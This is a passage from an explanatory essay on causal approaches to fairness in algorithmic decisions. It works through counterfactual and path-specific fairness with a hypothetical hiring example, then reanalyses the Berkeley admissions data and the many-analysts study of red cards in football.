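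Deleting religion leaves the software with one hiring rate per district. The firm hired 340 of the 600 applicants from the richer district (56.7%) and 90 of the 400 from the poorer one (22.5%). Since 80% of majority applicants but only 40% of minority applicants come from the richer district, the average scores still differ:

Gap = (0.8 − 0.4) × (56.7 − 22.5) = 13.7

To average over religion, the firm keeps religion in the training data but gives each applicant the mean of the two religions' hiring rates in their district. It weights each religion by its share of all applicants, which is half. The scores are 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55 for the richer district and 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 for the poorer one:

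Gap = (0.8 − 0.4) × (55 − 25) = 12

Deleting religion leaves 1.7 points more because district partly stands in for it. Among people of the same religion, coming from the richer district raises the hiring rate by 30 points. Without religion in the data, the districts seem to differ by 34.2 points. The extra 4.2 points appear because the interviewers favoured the majority, who make up two-thirds of applicants from the richer district and a quarter of those from the poorer one. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes Prince and Schwarcz's legal definition of proxy discrimination, which fits the 1.7 points. Under this definition, a variable predicts the outcome because the protected attribute itself influences that outcome.

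Averaging is the right correction for anyone who objects only to the interviewers' penalty. The housing researcher, who draws district as a mediator, would choose averaging if the path through district is permissible and giving everyone the same score if it is not. The sociologist, who draws district as a confounder, would choose averaging if spurious gaps are not discrimination and giving everyone the same score if inherited disadvantage counts whatever its source. On either diagram, deleting religion is enough only under the weaker norm that the software must give people from the same district the same score.

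### Counterfactual fairness

The best-known formal criterion comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X=x, A=a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X=x, A=a)

Here X stands for the person's recorded characteristics, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction they would have received if their protected attribute had been a′. To calculate Ŷ(a′), the analyst infers the person's unrecorded background factors from their record, changes the attribute to a′, and recalculates everything downstream of it.

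A score is therefore always counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. On the sociologist's diagram, religion does not affect district, so the scores that leave gaps of 13.7 and 12 points are both counterfactually fair. Neither score is counterfactually fair on the housing researcher's diagram, because some applicants would have grown up in a different district if they had belonged to the other religion.

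Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption, each stronger than the one before:

1. Use only recorded variables that the protected attribute does not affect. This requires some knowledge of causal order and nothing else, but there may be few such variables. The housing researcher has none, so everyone gets 43%.
2. Assume that a hidden variable, such as knowledge or talent, affects the recorded ones. Estimate it for each person and base the score on it.
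3. Write a full equation for each variable, for example as an effect of the protected attribute plus a personal remainder. Base the score on the remainders.

At the third level, the housing researcher could compare each applicant with others of the same religion. Z is 1 for the richer district and 0 for the poorer one, and its average is 0.8 in the majority and 0.4 in the minority. With 30 points for the difference between districts, the score is:

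Score = 43 + 30 × (Z − average Z for that religion)

Majority applicants get 49 or 19, depending on their district, and minority applicants get 61 or 31. Both groups average 43. A minority applicant from the richer district scores highest because it was harder for minority families to live there. But the firm would treat two people from the same district differently because of their religion, which is hard to reconcile with the test in Carson.

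The equation also assumes that belonging to the minority lowers everyone's Z by 0.4. That is impossible for a variable that is either 0 or 1, though it might be roughly true of a measure of school quality. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions generally can't be falsified, even with experimental data, and should be treated as provisional.

"Counterfactual Fairness" (Kusner et al., 2017) tests its method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The paper assumes that race and sex affect both predictors, so it cannot use the first level of the method, which allows only observed features that race and sex do not affect.

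| Predictor | Typical error |
|---|---|
| All variables, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex deleted | 0.894 |
| Estimated "knowledge" (level 2) | 0.929 |
| Personal remainders (level 3) | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors were 5% to 6% larger than those of the predictor that used all the variables. Kusner and colleagues thought that first-year grades were biased too, so part of this extra error may come from not reproducing the bias.

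"Counterfactual Fairness" shows that deleting the protected attribute can make a fair prediction unfair. In its example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will therefore overcharge people of that race. If the insurer includes race in a linear regression, the regression subtracts the part of the colour preference that comes from race, and what remains measures aggression. This works only because race has no effect on accidents in the example. If it did, the regression would include that effect in the price.

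### Resolving variables and proxies

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) ask the analyst to label variables instead of imagining each person's life in another group. A resolving variable, such as choice of department at Berkeley, is one that the protected attribute affects in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. A proxy, such as a name, is one that the attribute affects and that the analyst thinks should not influence the decision.

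Each label goes with a different starting point. A sceptic objects to every path from the protected attribute to the score unless a resolving variable lies on it. Someone with what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint accepts every path unless it runs through a proxy. The test for proxy discrimination is whether the score would change if someone intervened on the proxy P:

P(score | do(P=p)) = P(score | do(P=p′))

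Suppose the firm adds an aptitude test, and the schools in the richer district raise people's results by 8 points. The firm decides to treat district as a proxy. It can't simply delete district, because the test results still carry its influence. The software has to know each applicant's district in order to cancel that influence:

Score = weight × (test result − 8 × Z)

An applicant from the richer district with a result of 70 then gets the same score as one from the poorer district with 62. The 8 points must be the effect of district itself. If religion also affects test results in other ways, it is a common cause of district and test result, so the raw difference in results between the districts would not correctly measure that effect. The correction does not remove those other effects of religion, since they are acceptable from the benevolent viewpoint.

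If the firm instead accepts district as a resolving variable, it has to remove the influence of religion on test results that doesn't pass through district. The software can subtract this influence only if it has the applicant's religion as an input. Otherwise the firm has to stop using the test, which also removes the influence of schooling that it had decided to accept.

Both labels apply only to variables that the protected attribute affects. On the sociologist's diagram, district can't be a proxy, so a score based on it passes both tests even if the firm rejects people for their address. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) stresses that both criteria need a valid diagram. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that, in general, no test based only on the data can determine whether a score has an unresolved path from the protected attribute.

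### Choosing between paths

A variable can lie on both a fair path and an unfair one. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) judge each path separately, defining discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along disallowed paths. In one of their examples, a construction agency may reject women who fail a strength test that the work requires, but may not penalise applicants for having children. Kilbertus and colleagues regard judging every path separately as tedious in practice.

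Their procedure is to find the model that fits the data best while keeping the unfair effect within chosen limits:

Maximise the likelihood of the data, subject to: lower limit ≤ unfair effect ≤ upper limit

Setting both limits to zero removes the effect. Nabi and Shpitser add that new applicants still come from the unfair world, so the software should not use all their characteristics as recorded. For characteristics whose distribution the correction has changed, it should average over the possible values instead.

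In a linear model, removing the direct effect in this way means dropping the protected attribute from the regression. At the firm, that gives the score with a 13.7-point gap. Averaging over religion also removes the direct effect but leaves a 12-point gap, so two analysts could agree on the diagram and the norm and still produce different scores. The regression without religion is fitted as closely as possible to the interviewers' decisions, so it gives district some of the weight that religion had. Averaging keeps the district effect at 30 points, which makes it the better choice if the aim is to undo the interviewers' penalty.

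In more flexible models, constraining the direct effect of race can give different results from deleting race. Nabi and Shpitser predicted reoffending with the COMPAS data, allowing race to affect the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. The unconstrained model was right 67.8% of the time, the constrained one 66.4%, and a model without race 64.0%.

Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) develops the same idea for individuals. Kusner and colleagues also describe a version of their criterion that lets a university use applicants' choice of course when the analyst considers that choice fair.

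Plečko and Bareinboim sort groups of variables instead of paths. The analyst lists the variables that the business needs to use, called the business necessity set, and the correction removes the direct effect along with any indirect or spurious effect that the list does not cover. If the list contains only mediators, for example, the correction removes the direct and spurious effects. At the firm, it permits the 12-point gap if district is on the list and removes it otherwise, whichever way the arrow points. Counterfactual fairness, by contrast, permits the gap on the sociologist's diagram and forbids it on the housing researcher's.

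*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) leaves the choice of impermissible paths to ethical standards and the context. If k mediators each carry one separate path, there are 2^k ways to sort those paths into fair and unfair, so ten mediators give 1,024. Suppose education carries 5 points of a hiring gap, experience 4 and career breaks 3. The eight possible sortings permit gaps of 0, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 or 12 points. The number of sortings grows much faster if the mediators also affect one another. Three mediators in a fixed order, each affecting all the later ones, create seven indirect paths and 128 ways to sort them.

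Some of these corrections are impossible to calculate, even when everyone accepts the diagram. Suppose parents' ambition affects both where a family lives and how well the child later performs at interviews, and the firm has no record of it. Under the housing researcher's diagram, the firm can then calculate the total effect of religion from its data, but not how much of that effect is direct and how much runs through district.

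Nabi and Shpitser suggest three responses when a missing variable prevents the analyst from calculating the unfair effect. The analyst can measure the variable or find a good substitute for it. Failing that, the analyst can limit the combined effect of a larger set of paths that includes the unfair one, such as the total effect. This works only if all the paths affect the outcome in the same direction, because otherwise an opposite effect could mask a large unfair one. Finally, the analyst can calculate a range that must contain the unfair effect. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows until the effect becomes calculable, which they call "redefining success". Deleting arrows this way can leave a diagram that nobody believes, and a correction based on it may not be fair to real applicants.

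### Which group statistic should an auditor check?

Nobody can observe how a person would have fared in another group, so counterfactual fairness is hard to check directly. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that it sometimes coincides with a statistic that anyone can calculate from the predictions. Which statistic that is depends on how the bias entered the data:

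| Source of bias | Example | Equivalent requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not who commits one | Demographic parity: equal rates of positive predictions in each group |
| Selection on the outcome | The data cover only people who had a lab test, which both illness and higher social status make more likely | Equalized odds: equal rates of positive predictions among people with the same actual outcome |
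| Selection on the predictors | The data cover only one bank's customers, and both finances and group membership affect who chooses that bank | Calibration: equal rates of the actual outcome among people with the same prediction |

Colliders explain why the examples call for different fairness checks. A counterfactually fair prediction uses only characteristics that the protected attribute does not affect. In the crime example, nothing connects those characteristics to race, so predictions should not differ by race. In the lab example, having a test is a collider between illness and social status. Studying only people who had one therefore associates social status with illness, and so with a fair prediction of illness. Among people with the same illness status, social status and the prediction are no longer associated, so equalized odds is the right check. At the bank, the collider connects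 group membership to the applicants' finances, so fair predictions may differ between groups, but people with the same prediction should repay at the same rate.

Anthis and Veitch tested this on the UCI Adult income data, simulating a protected attribute and adding each kind of bias in turn. Their fair predictor used the same averaging method as the firm's 12-point correction. On the matching statistic, the groups never differed by more than 0.004. On the other statistics they differed by 0.08 to 0.82, so an auditor who checked one of those would have rejected a fair predictor.

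The results also complicate the idea that fairness reduces accuracy. With measurement error, the fair predictor was right 77.0% of the time on the biased data, compared with 82.8% for the uncorrected one. On data without the added bias, the fair predictor was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the uncorrected one. It was also about one percentage point more accurate with selection on the outcome and equally accurate with selection on the predictors.

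These equivalences need strong assumptions. Effects must not cancel out by coincidence, and nothing in the diagram may cause the protected attribute, which excludes the sociologist's diagram. The link between the attribute and the outcome must also be "purely spurious", meaning that only characteristics unaffected by the attribute help predict the outcome within each group. This excludes the housing researcher's diagram, where religion affects district and district predicts hiring, so averaging is not counterfactually fair on that diagram.

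### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claim a much more general equivalence. They argue that a counterfactually fair predictor depends only on hidden factors unrelated to the protected attribute, so its predictions must have the same distribution in every group. For the reverse direction, they take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as an estimate of the hidden factors. A new predictor that repeats this estimate is then counterfactually fair. If they are right, an organisation could skip the causal modelling and equalise the distribution of its predictions across groups.

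Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects both general claims. Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, points out that a fair predictor may use causes of the protected attribute. So in the sociologist's diagram, a score based on district is counterfactually fair even though the average scores of the two religions differ by 12 points.

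The reverse claim fails because calling a prediction a hidden factor does not make it a cause. Suppose the firm hires people at random with the chances calculated earlier (49% or 19% for majority applicants, 61% or 31% for minority applicants). Both groups have a hiring rate of 43%, so the decisions satisfy demographic parity. Suppose also that every minority family in the richer district would have lived there as majority members. Their children have a 61% chance of a job but would have had a 49% chance if they had belonged to the majority, so the decisions are not counterfactually fair.

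Silva's counterexample uses test scores that follow a bell curve in each group. Standardising the scores within each group gives both groups the same distribution. Whether the result is counterfactually fair depends on how closely a person's score in one group would match their score in the other. No experiment can measure this, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

Rosenblatt and Witter state that they assume they are free to choose the causal model. Their argument from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness therefore shows that the predictor is counterfactually fair under some model, not that it is fair under the true one. Silva has the stronger argument on whether the two criteria are equivalent. But Silva agrees that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in simple diagrams where nothing causes the protected attribute and the predictor uses only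 hidden factors unrelated to it. In those cases, anyone who objects to demographic parity on principle must also object to counterfactual fairness.

### When fairness requires a lottery

A correction can satisfy its criterion and still lead to decisions that few people want. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) simulates a college with 100,000 applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both applicants' preparation and their scores on an admissions test. The college sees only race and test scores. It wants to admit people who will graduate, and also places some value on admitting members of a disadvantaged group.

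For every causal criterion that Nilforoshan and colleagues tested, the best policy that met it produced fewer graduates and admitted fewer students from the disadvantaged group than some unconstrained policy. The college could have increased both numbers by using a separate admissions threshold for each group. The researchers prove that the same is true for almost every possible distribution of applicants under most of these criteria, including counterfactual and path-specific fairness.

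Such policies are called "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that every decision-maker in a certain class would prefer the same alternative. These decision-makers all want more graduates, none regards diversity as bad, and they differ only in how much they value it. The term does not imply that every racial group is worse off. Someone who thinks it wrong to set different thresholds by race, whatever the results, is outside this class and has no reason to prefer the alternative.

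In the simulation, counterfactual fairness forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of their test scores. A path-specific criterion that blocked only the path from race through opportunities directly to the test score had the same effect.

The housing researcher's diagram leads to the same result. Suppose again that minority families in the richer district would also have lived there as majority members, and that majority families in the poorer district would also have lived there as minority members. A fair rule based on religion and district then has to meet these conditions:

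- Minority applicants from the richer district must have the same chance as majority applicants from that district.
- Half of the majority applicants from the richer district would have come from the poorer one had they belonged to the minority. For their average chance to stay the same, minority applicants from the poorer district must have that chance too.
- Majority applicants from the poorer district must have the same chance as minority applicants from that district.

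Everyone therefore has the same chance of a job. If the firm also recorded a characteristic that religion does not affect, such as age, it could use only that characteristic.

If race changed everyone's test score by the same amount, the college could avoid a lottery by setting thresholds that differed by that amount. Kusner and colleagues make this kind of assumption at their third level. Nilforoshan and colleagues think it will rarely hold, since race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. Some path-specific criteria also avoid the lottery by requiring equality only on average within broader groups of applicants, but the resulting policies are usually still dominated.

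Silva's reply to Rosenblatt and Witter also applies to this result. Counterfactual fairness restricts the information a predictor may use, and a coin toss satisfies it. Silva says that nobody should expect the definition alone to allocate places or loans well, and that an institution can pursue other aims when it turns predictions into decisions. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it doesn't help a college when the restriction has removed all the useful information about its applicants.

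A more serious criticism, according to Silva, is that a corrected score may not match what will happen. If customers avoid businesses owned by members of a minority, those owners are more likely to default on their loans, and a lender who ignores this may leave some of them in debt. Silva answers that the borrower should not have to bear the whole cost of failure. Governments or charities could cover part of it, or governments could give banks tax incentives to lend.

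## What happened when experts analysed the same discrimination data?

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, decided on 12,763 applications for graduate study. It admitted 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell studied the decisions to find out whether the university discriminated against women. In 1975 they reported no comparable pattern within departments. Women had more often applied to departments that were hard to get into.

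Statisticians and computer scientists have reanalysed the case ever since. They mostly agree on the arithmetic, but not on the diagram.

### How the gap disappeared

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) prints the counts for the six largest departments, labelled A to F. Two of them are enough to show what happened:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
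| Department F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| Both together | 534 of 1,198 (45%) | 113 of 449 (25%) |

Women did better than men in each department and much worse in the two combined. Of these applicants, 69% of the men chose Department A, which admitted most people, while 76% of the women chose Department F, which rejected nearly everyone. The combined rates are averages that reflect those choices:

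Men: 0.69 × 62 + 0.31 × 6 = 45

Women: 0.24 × 82 + 0.76 × 7 = 25

This is Simpson's paradox again, as in Lindley and Novick's table of patients and plants.

The six departments together admitted 44.5% of men and 30.4% of women. To compare the sexes fairly within departments, an analyst has to give both the same mix of departments, and the result depends on which mix. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, used the mix for all applicants and concluded that, if anything, the process worked against men. The same counts give two other answers:

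| Mix of departments | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sex's own | 44.5% | 30.4% | −14 points |
| Women's mix for both | 30.2% | 30.4% | 0 |
| All applicants' mix for both | 39% | 43% | 4 points |
| Men's mix for both | 44.5% | 51.6% | 7 points |

If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, 555 women would have got in instead of 557. If each had admitted men at its rate for women, about 1,389 men would have got in instead of 1,198. Nearly all the extra men would have been in Department A, the only one of the six with a large difference between men's and women's admission rates.

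With men as the starting point, Pearl's formulas give a direct effect of 7 points in women's favour and an indirect effect of 14 points against them. The total effect is also 14 points against them, so the direct and indirect effects do not sum to the total. The advantage women had in Department A would have helped them more if they had applied there as often as men did, but only 6% of the women applied there.

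### Department as a mediator

The usual diagram has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex directly to admission. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) interprets the overall admission rates as reflecting both routes from sex to admission, and the rates within each department as reflecting only the direct one.

Bickel and his colleagues explained the data causally, though they drew no diagram. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) quotes their conclusion that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded. Bickel's group blamed these earlier influences, not the admissions committees. The 2018 paper points out that someone can fully accept this explanation and still call the outcome unfair.

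The case can also be described without mentioning causes. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) uses a statistic called conditional demographic parity, which compares groups among people who share some characteristic. Berkeley's decisions look biased overall, but not among people who applied to the same department.

But an analyst needs a reason to compare applicants within departments. The gap would also vanish among applicants who received the same decision, and nobody would accept that as a defence. Department is a better choice because it comes before the decision and affects it, which is a causal claim. Drawing the diagram makes that claim explicit, and in this case it gave a critic something specific to dispute.

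### Kruskal's objection

The critic was the statistician William Kruskal, whose exchange with Bickel appeared in a 1977 collection. Kruskal objected that a hidden factor, such as the state an applicant lived in, might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Comparing men and women within a department could then give the wrong answer.

An invented example shows how badly an analysis can go wrong. A university has two departments with identical admission rules. Each admits 70% of in-state men and 20% of out-of-state men, and admits women at rates 15 points lower in both groups. The applicants are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each sex lives in the state.

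| | State residents admitted | Others admitted | All admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1, men | 336 of 480 (70%) | 64 of 320 (20%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Department 1, women | 99 of 180 (55%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Department 2, men | 14 of 20 (70%) | 36 of 180 (20%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Department 2, women | 176 of 320 (55%) | 24 of 480 (5%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |

An analyst without a record of where people live sees only the last column. Men and women have equal chances of admission in each department, but overall the university admits 45% of men and 30% of women. This closely resembles the pattern in Berkeley's six largest departments. The analyst would clear the committees of discrimination, although they penalise every woman and that penalty causes the whole gap.

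The comparison fails because sex and state residence both affect where people apply, which makes department a collider. In Department 1, 90% of the women are state residents, compared with 60% of the men, and this advantage hides the penalty by exactly offsetting it.

Pearl's answer is to intervene on department instead of conditioning on it. The direct effect is then the difference between men and women if everyone had to apply to the same department, d:

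P(admitted | do(woman), do(department = d)) − P(admitted | do(man), do(department = d))

In the example, this is 30% − 45% = −15 points for either department, which is the true penalty. No university would run that experiment, but if one kept records of residence, an analyst could calculate the result by comparing men and women from the same place within each department.

In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) say they know of no later paper on Berkeley that addresses Kruskal's objection. Even Pearl assumes in his analysis that the data include any common causes. Bhadane and colleagues suggest technical skill as another hidden factor, since it could lead people to apply to certain departments and also help them get in.

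Hidden factors could also explain away a difference in the data. Department A's preference for women is statistically significant, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, so on the simple mediator diagram it looks like discrimination against men. But the women who applied there may have been unusually well qualified, and the counts don't include qualifications.

### A test that Berkeley could not fail

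Bhadane and colleagues asked what the data can establish if hidden factors may affect both department and admission. Their method comes from research on instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable that affects an outcome only through another variable and has no common cause with either. If Berkeley's committees ignored sex, sex affected admission only through department and would qualify as an instrument.

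In 1995, Pearl showed that data from any such diagram must satisfy certain inequalities. With A for sex, M for department and Y for admission, every department m has to meet this condition:

max P(M=m, Y=1 | A=a) + max P(M=m, Y=0 | A=a) ≤ 1

Each "max" takes the higher of the men's and women's figures. In the first term, the figure is the share of each sex who applied to the department and got in, and in the second it is the share who applied there and did not.

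Suppose 80% of all men apply to one department and get in, while 60% of all women apply to it and get rejected. These shares add up to 140%, so if men and women start out alike, at least 40% of people would have applied there whichever sex they were, and would have got in as men but not as women. No hidden factor, such as talent or address, can explain that difference, because these are the same people in both cases, so the committee must have responded to sex.

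Berkeley's data are far from this. The highest sum is 0.32, in Department C. To allow for chance, Bhadane and colleagues drew a million sets of probabilities compatible with the counts, and all of them satisfied the inequalities. They also proved that whenever data like these satisfy the inequalities, some diagram without an arrow from sex to admission can reproduce the data exactly.

They call the question of whether Berkeley was fair "undecidable", because diagrams with that arrow can also reproduce the data. The invented university, for example, passes the test because its sums are 0.8 in both departments, even though it marks down every woman.

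The result is even weaker than the million successful draws might suggest, because a department can fail only if the share of men who apply to it and the share of women who apply to it add up to more than 1. At Berkeley, the highest total was 0.44, for Department C, where 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied. Because applicants were spread over several departments, the data would have passed even if all six had admitted every man and rejected every woman, so the result is not evidence of how the committees behaved.

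The range of possible effects is correspondingly wide. Bhadane and colleagues take a formula from earlier work that gives limits for the effect of sex when everyone has to apply to the same department. If everyone had to apply to Department A, being a woman could have changed the chance of admission by anywhere from −84 to +80 percentage points.

These limits allow for hidden factors of any strength, however implausible. At the lower limit, Department A would have accepted only about 5% of all the women if they had all applied there, and the hidden factor would have had to lead every woman in that 5% to apply. It is very implausible that state of residence had such an effect, so Bickel's conclusion remains far more plausible than the extremes. But it depends on a judgement about how strong the hidden factors were, which can't be determined from the counts.

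The choice of diagram mattered more here than the choice between definitions of fairness. Bhadane and colleagues compared three definitions. The first requires that the diagram has no arrow from sex to admission, the second that intervening on sex makes no difference to admission rates once department is fixed, and the third that it makes no difference to any individual. On a given diagram, all three lead to the same statistical test. The test is whether men and women have equal admission rates within each department if there are no hidden factors, and whether the data satisfy the inequalities if there are. Counterfactual fairness in its basic form differs because it also counts the route through department. It requires equal overall rates on both diagrams, so Berkeley fails it.

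Even without hidden factors, equal admission rates don't prove that a committee ignored sex. A committee could toss a coin for each applicant, admitting men on heads and women on tails. It would admit half of each sex, yet every decision would have gone the other way if the applicant's sex had been different. Bhadane and colleagues use a slightly more complicated version of this example. Unequal rates, however, would establish that sex affected admission on the simple diagram.

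### If the direct effect were zero

Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argue that even if the missing records showed that sex had no direct effect at Berkeley, this would not settle whether women faced discrimination. A committee that never looked at an applicant's recorded sex could still guess it from a personal statement and use that guess in its decision. On a diagram that includes the statement, this discrimination would appear as an indirect path from sex to admission through the statement.

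The path through department could also include discrimination by the university. For example, a department might advertise in a way that put women off, or pay its female students less than equally qualified men, and its admission rates would still look fair.

Their most awkward example is a university that cuts funding for the programmes women prefer, which leaves those programmes with fewer places and makes women less likely to be admitted. The usual diagram cannot represent the decision to cut funding, because its variables are each applicant's sex, choice of department and result, and the funding policy is the same for every applicant. An analyst would have to compare universities, or one university over time, to study the policy's effect.

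This is consistent with Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who concluded that admissions committees did not discriminate, but it contradicts the common retelling in which the gap was an illusion. Women were admitted at a lower rate than men, and the diagram only helps to separate the possible reasons.

### Twenty-nine teams and one question

The argument about Berkeley developed over half a century, but in a more recent project many researchers analysed the same data at the same time. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues recruited 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, to find out whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. Unlike the two economists in the Harvard case, these analysts were not working for opposing sides.

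The data covered 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13, and the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers. Two people who did not know the purpose of the study rated skin tone from photographs, which were available for 1,586 players. The data also included each player's position, height, weight, age, club and league.

The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with very dark skin than for players with very light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect towards more red cards for darker-skinned players, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant effect in the other direction.

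All the teams took account of how many games a player had played. Beyond that, they used 21 different combinations of control variables:

| Control variable | Share of teams that used it |
|---|---|
| Position | 69% |
| Height | 38% |
| Weight | 38% |
| League country | 24% |
| Age | 24% |
| Goals scored | 21% |
| Club | 14% |

The estimates agreed more closely than their full range suggests, since 24 of the 29 lie between 1.02 and 1.48. The two highest, 2.88 and 2.93, were very imprecise, and the confidence interval for the latter ran from 0.11 to 78.66. But someone who read only one team's paper would still have had nearly a one-in-three chance of seeing no significant effect reported.

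Silberzahn and colleagues found little that explained why the teams' results differed. Teams with more statistical expertise disagreed about as much as the others. Analyses that other teams rated highly were as varied as those they rated poorly. The team leaders' initial beliefs did not predict their findings.

Differences in control variables did not explain all the variation in results. Three teams controlled only for games played but used different statistical models, and they reported ratios of 1.38, 1.39 and 1.71.

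One argument about controls did depend on facts. The dataset listed each player's club and league at the time the company compiled it, not when he received the card, and many players had moved in between. One team leader found that controlling for club and league might explain why some teams saw no significant effect. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, and let each team decide which version to keep.

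Discussion brought the analysts' opinions closer together. By the end, 78% agreed that darker players received more red cards for unknown reasons. Asked about the likely cause, they rated their agreement on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 3.4 for referee bias and 4.2 for something unrecorded, such as the players' behaviour. Silberzahn and colleagues had warned that the data could not identify causes.

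### Was the question too vague?

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the data in 2021 and blamed the spread mainly on the question. From the teams' reports, they concluded that the analysts had been answering at least four different ones:

| Question | Suitable controls |
|---|---|
| Do darker players get more red cards? | None, apart from games played |
| Do referees treat darker players differently when all else is equal? | Other reasons for red cards that differ with skin tone |
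| Which variables best predict red cards? | Anything that improves the prediction |
| Can an unusual method find something new? | No fixed rule |

Only the question about equal treatment concerns discrimination, and Auspurg and Brüderl drew a causal diagram for it. They treated position, height, weight and the share of games won as mediators to control for, because each might affect red cards for reasons unrelated to bias. They also controlled for age, because players with darker skin had entered these leagues more recently and so tended to differ in age. They left out goals, which six teams had used, because a player who has been sent off cannot score, so goals are partly an effect of red cards.

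The diagram did not settle whether to control for a player's club. Club might be a mediator, if some clubs teach a rougher style of play. It might also be a collider, if getting into a top club depends both on discrimination and on a player's ability to avoid red cards. Auspurg and Brüderl therefore ran their models with and without it. They also varied the other controls and how those controls entered the model, producing 486 versions in total.

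The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but the standard deviation was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the teams. Of the choices, including club made the most difference, lowering the ratio by about 0.12.

This is good evidence that researchers can reasonably disagree about controls without getting very different results. It is weaker evidence that the vague question caused the original spread. Two extreme estimates account for much of the contrast, since the teams' standard deviation falls from 0.45 to about 0.18 without them. The 486 versions also all used the same type of regression, whereas the teams used many types.

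The 486 versions include models with no controls, which test only whether darker-skinned players get more red cards. Those models gave much the same results as the models designed to detect unequal treatment, so confusing the two questions would have made little difference to the estimates in this dataset. The spread must have come largely from the other two approaches or from statistical technique. Auspurg and Brüderl could not check this directly, because most teams never stated which question they were answering.

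The distinction still affects how to interpret an odds ratio of 1.3. It summarises who gets sent off if the question is descriptive, but if the question is about equal treatment, reporting it amounts to claiming that referees treat players unequally.

Auspurg and Brüderl doubted that referees were racially biased, even though their estimates were consistent. They calculated that an unrecorded mediator with a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would be enough to make the effect statistically insignificant. They thought such a mediator probably existed, and suggested the exact minutes each man played or how often he committed fouls. They also found that darker players received fewer yellow cards, the milder penalty, which would be unexpected if referees were biased against them. They concluded that better data would very likely show no racial bias.

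That goes further than their calculation, which shows how strong a missing variable would have to be but not whether one exists. An effect can also lose statistical significance without being zero. Their caution about the existing estimate is sound, but the confident prediction is not much better supported than the accusation.

Kruskal's objection also applies to football. A competitive temperament might lead a player into a certain position and also get him sent off. Position would then be a collider, like department at Berkeley, and controlling for it could bias the estimate. Auspurg and Brüderl acknowledge the problem, which affects the two-thirds of their 486 versions that control for position.

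Recording more variables would help only if the referees' own judgements did not shape them. Official foul counts, which seem an obvious control, record the fouls that referees call rather than the fouls that players commit. If referees more readily see a foul when a dark-skinned player makes the tackle, the count partly reflects the bias under study, as with officers' descriptions in police stop records. Someone other than the referee would have to judge the tackles to separate the player's conduct from the referee's perception of it.

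## Can race or sex be separated from what it is said to cause?

All the diagrams of Berkeley's admissions show sex and department as two separate things. The same is true of religion and childhood district in the hiring dispute. The housing researcher and the sociologist disagree about which way the arrow points, but both assume that it connects two separate things.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the assumption that race can be separated from what it is said to cause. She argues that race is a social status consisting partly of norms and expectations about such things as work, names, schooling and neighbourhoods. If she is right, some variables that analysts draw as causes or effects of race may be parts of it, and it is a mistake to ask whether those variables are confounders or mediators.

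### Parts and causes

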